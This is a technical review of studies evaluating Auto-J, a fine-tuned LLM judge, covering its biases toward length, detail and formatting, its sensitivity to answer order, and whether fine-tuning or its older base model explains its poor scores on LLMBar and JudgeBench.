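Huang and colleagues ran Auto-J on LLMBar and reported 70.0% accuracy on the natural pairs, but 20.9% on Neighbor, 21.7% on GPTInst, 46.8% on GPTOut and 23.9% on Manual. Park and colleagues got almost the same results. The table gives their scores alongside GPT-4's, which come from Zeng and colleagues.

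| Judge (accuracy, %) | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 71.0 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 20.1 | 28.8 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.0 | 32.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 44.8 |
| The same, trained on preference data | 81.5 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 63.7 |
| The same, with OffsetBias data added | 86.5 | 81.0 | 91.8 | 60.6 | 71.7 | 76.3 |
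| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |

Huang and colleagues list the same GPT-4 scores as Zeng and colleagues but attribute them to the November 2023 version. Zeng and colleagues used the June version, so Huang and colleagues probably copied the scores under the wrong label. GPT-4's adversarial average rose to 82.8% when the prompt included rules and had GPT-4 write its own criteria and reference answer first.

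Park and colleagues scored each order separately, so a judge that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%. A score near 20% therefore suggests that something about the wrong answer attracts the judge. It would be weaker evidence under the both-orders rule from Auto-J's original test, where random choices between two answers would score only 25%. Huang and colleagues do not state their rule, but their scores are so close to Park and colleagues' that they probably did not use the both-orders rule.

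Ties also complicate the results, because Auto-J's prompt allows them but LLMBar has none. Neither team says how it counted them. If ties counted as errors, a judge that often declared them could score below 50% without preferring the wrong answers. But Auto-J scored 27.4%, so it would have had to declare a tie in about 45% of cases to have chosen right and wrong answers equally often. That is unlikely, because only 7% of its pairwise training examples were ties. Auto-J probably did prefer the wrong answer on most of the adversarial pairs. GPTOut is the exception, because Auto-J's score there is close to chance.

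### Which kinds of polish matter

LLMBar's wrong answers may be longer, more detailed, better formatted and more confident all at once, so the benchmark cannot show which of these features led Auto-J to choose them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test position or length separately. JudgeBiasBench tests them separately. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after each kind of edit, so lower is better.

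| Judge | Length | Specific detail | Formatting | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 73.8% | 75.1% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| JudgeLM | 59.1% | 30.7% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 31.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.0% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Selene 1 Mini | 23.9% | 25.9% | 47.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
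| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

Of the 18 judges, Auto-J was the most easily misled by length, specific detail (such as numbers and technical terms) and attractive formatting. A confident tone (45.5%) and citations of authority (42.4%) affected it less, but still substantially.

These results fit the training criteria, which emphasize rich detail and clear layout. In one EvalBiasBench example, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. One answer makes the modest claim that regular exercise can help. The other cites a 2019 study to claim that 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even cure them. Auto-J chose the overstated answer. Its reasons included "information richness", the name of the training criterion, and it also called this answer more accurate because it cited a study. Auto-J could not look up the study, so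 it was treating the presence of a citation as evidence of accuracy.

Park and colleagues considered treating formatting as a separate bias but decided against it, because bullet points did not consistently mislead most of the models they tested. This does not contradict the result for Auto-J, because Auto-J may be more sensitive to formatting than most models.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Huang and colleagues count the low LLMBar scores among the failures caused by turning a general model into a task-specific classifier. But GPT-3.5, which was not trained as a judge, averaged only 31.0% on the adversarial pairs, barely better than Auto-J.

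GPT-3.5's score results partly from how Zeng and colleagues chose the pairs. They had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The test therefore consists largely of pairs that ChatGPT misjudges. They did not use Auto-J to select pairs, so its low score shows that it shares many of ChatGPT's weaknesses.

Other general models of the time shared these weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues found that prompted judges based on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a larger relative of Auto-J's base model, also struggled to beat chance on the adversarial pairs. On EvalBiasBench's length items, LLaMA-2-70B-chat got every judgment wrong. As with the tests of factuality and safety, nobody seems to have tested Auto-J's base model, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which would be the most useful control. The available evidence suggests that the base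 model already had a similar weakness and that fine-tuning did not remove it.

Fine-tuning can reduce a judge's preference for polished answers. Training LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 preference and rating examples raised its adversarial average from 44.8% to 63.7%. Adding 8,504 OffsetBias examples, in which the worse answer is the more polished one, raised it to 76.3%. The second gain comes partly from training on examples similar to the test, because some of the added examples follow the GPTInst recipe. The first gain is better evidence that training a judge does not in itself make it prefer polished answers. Auto-J had only 3,436 pairwise training examples and an older base model.

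Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning practices may encourage judges to rely on superficial features, since the fine-tuned judges in their study were generally more biased than the prompted ones. However, many of the prompted judges were also much larger and newer. In comparisons with the same base model, the fine-tuned judges were less biased. Selene 1 Mini, a judge fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, had an overall rate of 23.9%, against 31.6% for the general Llama model. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge without any examples designed to counter bias, its rate fell from 26.9% to 20.7%. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, whereas Auto-J learned to imitate GPT-4's text, so the training method may affect bias as well as the data.

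Writing reasons before the verdict probably does not protect Auto-J. Zeng and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its average accuracy on adversarial tests from 80.8% to 76.6%, and that the reasoning often showed a stronger bias toward the polished answer. Models trained extensively to reason may do better, since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the least biased judges on JudgeBiasBench. But they are also more capable in general, so reasoning may not be the cause.

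### A preference for GPT-4's answers

Training on GPT-4's judgments may also have biased Auto-J toward answers that resemble GPT-4's own. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using Auto-J's training data but not Auto-J itself. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the pairwise examples with GPT-4's judgments, and a second copy on the same queries and answers with GPT-3.5's judgments.

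On MT-Bench pairs where one answer came from GPT-4, human judges preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time. The judge taught by GPT-4 chose it 75.3% of the time, and the one taught by GPT-3.5 chose it 66.5%. The gap between the two judges is better evidence than the gap with humans, because the human figure seems to count ties against GPT-4, while the team had removed ties from the judges' training data.

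The difference also appeared on pairs from the OffsetBias dataset, where GPT-4 had written the worse answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's judgments was right on 18.2% of them, compared with 26.9% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's and 32.2% for Mistral-7B before training. On these pairs, fine-tuning on Auto-J's data did make the model more likely to prefer polished answers that contained errors. The judge trained on GPT-4's judgments was still slightly more accurate on ordinary preference tests, scoring 70.0% on MT-Bench against 69.5% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's.

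Liu and colleagues then kept only the examples where both teachers had given the same verdict, so that only the critiques differed. The judge taught by GPT-4 still did worse on the OffsetBias pairs, at 18.0% versus 23.0% for the other judge. This matters for Auto-J because its developers checked GPT-4's verdicts but not its critiques. A critique can overrate detail and citations even when the verdict is correct, and Auto-J learns from both.

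It is unclear how much of this is a preference for GPT-4 in particular. GPT-4's answers in OffsetBias are polished by design, so a judge that favors polish would fail on them whoever wrote them. Auto-J's LLMBar results are also evidence against a strong preference for GPT-4, because Auto-J's best adversarial set was GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers. This evidence is weak, since GPTOut has only 47 pairs and its wrong answers are of a different kind from those in the other sets. Still, a general preference for detail and polish, which GPT-4's answers often have, would explain most of the results.

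### Training judges to resist polish

Better training data can reduce these biases even without a new base model. Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful verdicts from Auto-J's training data and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the critiques to focus on serious flaws. Mistral-7B trained on the revised data scored 39.1% on the OffsetBias pairs, up from 18.2%, but still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Its accuracy on MT-Bench rose slightly to 71.5%.

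Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the biases they then tested. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell to 10.8%, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% after the misleading edits, which should have made the task harder. It had probably learned to count length, detail or formatting against an answer. That helps on a test where the worse answer always has these features, but it could be a new bias when a long, detailed answer is better.

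## Tests with objectively correct answers, and judges built since

Most of the tests so far compare Auto-J with human preferences, but people may not know which answer to a hard mathematics or programming question is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses labels that do not depend on anyone's preference, and Auto-J scored 36.6% on it. That is a poor result, but calling it "below random guessing" overstates the failure. The age of Auto-J's underlying model also seems a more likely cause than fine-tuning.

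### Why human preference is a weak standard

Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. Crowdworkers can usually assess instruction-following and style, but few can check a proof or find a bug under time pressure, so they may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible.

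The same problem affects Auto-J's training data, which Li and colleagues filtered using human labels. If a voter preferred a confident wrong answer, the filter kept a GPT-4 judgment that repeated the mistake and removed one that corrected it. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it is most likely with exam questions and code.

### How JudgeBench works

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A second model checked the labels so that formatting errors would not count as wrong answers.

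Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so Auto-J's length bias probably explains little of its score.

The method puts GPT-4o, but not Auto-J, at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o has to judge questions it finds difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the set made from GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% on a second set made from its own.

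| Judge (%) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (7B) | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 29.1 |
| JudgeLM (13B) | 26.6 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 26.9 | 54.6 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 38.3 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 52.3 |
| JudgeLM (33B) | 32.5 | 49.0 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 38.0 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 40.3 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 28.6 | 36.6 | 43.7 |
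| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 41.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 | – |
| Skywork (8B) | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, answers the question first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 | – |

Auto-J scored about the same as the much larger JudgeLM-33B and ten points higher than JudgeLM-13B, which is the same size as Auto-J. Its category scores are less informative, because the coding score has a margin of error of about 14 points and even the 15-point gap between mathematics and reasoning could be due to chance.

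In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give three reasons why most fine-tuned judges did badly: truncated answers, ties or unusable verdicts, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Only the last matters much for Auto-J. They truncated answers for PandaLM and JudgeLM, which accept less text, but not for Auto-J. With its official settings, Auto-J produced no unusable verdicts and only 33 ties in 700.

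### What score would guessing give?

JudgeBench shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge earns credit if it chooses the right answer both times, or chooses it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. This is more lenient than the rule in Auto-J's original test, where Auto-J would have earned no credit for a pair if it declared a tie in one order.

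Tan and colleagues compare the judges with a random baseline of 50%, but the expected score depends on how a judge guesses:

| Way of guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Choose one of the two answers at random, and again after the swap | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% |
| Choose among first, second and tie at random, and again after the swap | 1/9 + 2/9 = 33.3% |
| Choose one answer at random and keep to it after the swap | 50% |

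In the second row, 1/9 is the chance of being right twice and 2/9 the chance of being right once and tying once.

Auto-J was right on 128 of the 350 pairs (36.6%), with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 42%. This accuracy is clearly below the 50% baseline and above 25%, but not clearly different from 33.3%. The 50% baseline suits only a judge whose verdict never depends on the order of the two answers, and Auto-J's sometimes does.

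A fairer baseline is a judge that reverses its choice of winner as often as Auto-J and picks at random on the remaining pairs. Auto-J's verdict changed on 153 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Up to 33 of these changes may have been between a winner and a tie, so Auto-J reversed its choice of winner on 120 to 153 pairs. The baseline judge would therefore score 26% to 33%. Auto-J's 36.6% is slightly higher, so its stable verdicts probably contain a little information about correctness. By the same arithmetic, between 49% and 58% of its 700 individual verdicts were right.

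Swapping the answers changed 43.7% of Auto-J's verdicts here. This is surprising because Auto-J had seemed relatively insensitive to answer order, with only 16.6% of its verdicts changing on Li and colleagues' test. It also favored the second answer, choosing it 378 times and the first 289 times. JudgeBiasBench could not have detected this preference.

General models often become less stable on hard questions too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini, which has no judge-specific training, went from 12.7% to 38.0%, a steeper rise than Auto-J's. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two much stronger models, were steadier on the harder test. The order of the answers may decide more verdicts when a judge cannot tell which answer is right.

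### Fine-tuning or the old base model?

Huang and colleagues blamed fine-tuning for the weaknesses of judges like Auto-J. JudgeBench cannot show whether they were right about Auto-J, because Tan and colleagues did not test LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model that was fine-tuned to make it. Their results for other models are evidence against Huang and colleagues' explanation.

The clearest case is Skywork's pair of judges, made from Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 52.3% to 57.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned models were given a different prompt, which allowed ties and included an instruction to answer the question first. Still, fine-tuning evidently did not prevent the Skywork judges from recognizing correct answers. The LLaMA-3-8B judges on LLMBar also improved with training.

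Prometheus 2 beat its base model, Mistral-7B, by a wider margin, but this says less about judgment. Mistral-7B scored about 7% with either of two prompts. With one it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts, and with the other it declared a tie in 618. Fine-tuning mainly taught it to give usable verdicts. (The appendix lists Prometheus 2 at 38.3%, which is its score on the knowledge questions alone. Its overall score is 34.9%.)

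*CriticBench* (2024) provides the missing comparison between Auto-J and its base model, LLaMA-2-13B-chat. It measured how well models could tell whether single answers to reasoning questions were right or wrong. In the same setting, Auto-J scored 65.3 and the base model scored 42.9, compared with 50.8 for random guessing. The base model's below-chance score suggests that the setting suited it badly. Its best score in any of three settings was 58.4, so about seven points is a safer estimate of Auto-J's advantage. The objective evaluation in *CriticEval* (2024), another test of models as critics, also put Auto-J ahead of the base model, by 36.1 to 30.6 on one measure and 49.3 to 22.7 on another.

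These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning damaged Auto-J's ability to recognize correct answers. But they do not show how the base model would have scored on JudgeBench, whose questions are chosen to be hard for a much stronger model.

A more plausible explanation is that Auto-J could not have solved most of the problems itself. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answers, and each model's two scores were usually close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The scores differed more within individual subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 58.9% and judged 75.0% correctly, while in coding it solved 73.8% and judged 59.5% correctly.

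Size alone does not explain Auto-J's score of 36.6%, since a reward model with only 2 billion parameters scored 59.4%. But the gap exaggerates the difference in skill. The order of the answers does not affect reward models, so guessing would give them 50%, more than it would give Auto-J.

### Judges that reason at length

The best judge in Tan and colleagues' study was o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The model and prompt were the same each time, so the ten-point rise is good evidence that longer reasoning helps on questions like these. At the high setting, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

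This is consistent with the finding that Auto-J's critiques did not improve its verdicts. Auto-J's prompt tells it to compare the answers, not to solve the problem, and the official settings limit its output to 1,024 tokens. Telling GPT-4o to write its own answer first, along with other prompt changes, raised its score by almost six points. Nobody appears to have tried this with Auto-J, and a model that cannot solve the problem would probably gain little from it.

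### JudgeBench scores in 2026

Newer models score much higher on JudgeBench, but their scores should be interpreted with care. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two accuracies for each of 21 models on 154 JudgeBench items. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Its own verdict | Verdict calculated from 87 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 87.0% |
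| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Average of all 21 models | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The first figure is the one to compare with other judges. For the second, Cao and colleagues replaced the model's overall verdict with a weighted combination of its comparisons on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. They learned the weights from other JudgeBench pairs. This improved agreement with the labels on most of their datasets but lowered the average on JudgeBench. Weighing attributes may be a poor substitute for working out which answer is right.

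Even the first figure is not comparable with Auto-J's 36.6%, because each model gave its overall verdict in only one order, so guessing would score 50%. The closest equivalent for Auto-J is the share of its individual verdicts that were right, which was 49% to 58%. The items also differ slightly, since Cao and colleagues included pairs made from Claude's answers. With those caveats, Auto-J is roughly level with Qwen3.5-2B and far behind Qwen3.5-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters as Auto-J.

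Specialized judges have improved as well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 78.6% on JudgeBench for JEV, a judge that gives only a decision, and up to 82.6% for open models tuned for judging. The strongest reasoning judges scored higher. On the study's tasks overall, nine tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B scored between 85.2% and 89.0%, compared with 83.5% for the untuned model.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, also found that tuning gave a modest gain over a strong base model. On RewardBench, a mixed collection of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 84.8% and its untuned base model 82.1%. Two judges from Auto-J's generation, JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B, scored 46.6% and 53.0%. Most of the progress on this test therefore seems to come from better base models. Yang and colleagues did not test Auto-J.

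A judge can be insensitive to the order of the answers and still be inaccurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested CLM, which scores each answer separately and almost never changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. A generative judge of the same size, which compared the answers directly, changed 21.9% of its verdicts but was 14 to 32 points more accurate, depending on the benchmark.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

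Singh and colleagues found that judges did worse when assessing newer models' answers, which matters for Auto-J because its training answers are also old. The older models in their study solved 17% to 26% of the olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of answers contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model, as in JudgeBench.

They fine-tuned three base models on GPT-4o's judgments of these pairs, using supervised fine-tuning (as for Auto-J), direct preference optimization (DPO), or a combination of the two. DPO trains a model on bad judgments to avoid as well as good ones to imitate. A judge earned credit only if it judged a pair correctly in both orders.

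On mathematics, judges trained on the older answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when judging the newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, they lost 0.1 to 1.8 points. However, Singh and colleagues' figures for untuned models suggest that outdated training was not the main cause. The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, with questions absent from the training data.

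| Base model | Untuned: older → newer answers | Tuned on older answers: older → newer answers | Tuned on newer answers: newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 46.1% → 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 45.9% → 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 47.5% → 46.6% | 47.7% |

The untuned models lost about as much as the tuned ones, even though they had no judge training that could go out of date, so the newer answers were probably just harder to judge. The last column better measures the effect of outdated training. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, but by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the two methods that used DPO. Every tuned judge also beat its base model, which is further evidence that fine-tuning can help.

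Unfamiliar questions were a larger problem for some judges. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from the training data, then on answers to unfamiliar questions from the same source. For judges trained with supervised fine-tuning, the change in mathematics scores on the unfamiliar questions ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.7. The largest loss for any training method was 10.2 points, for Mistral-Small-24B with the combined method.

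These results suggest that retraining Auto-J on current answers would improve it only slightly, and that a newer base model would help more. This estimate is uncertain because Singh and colleagues' older and newer models came out at most nine months apart, while Auto-J's training answers are now about three years old.
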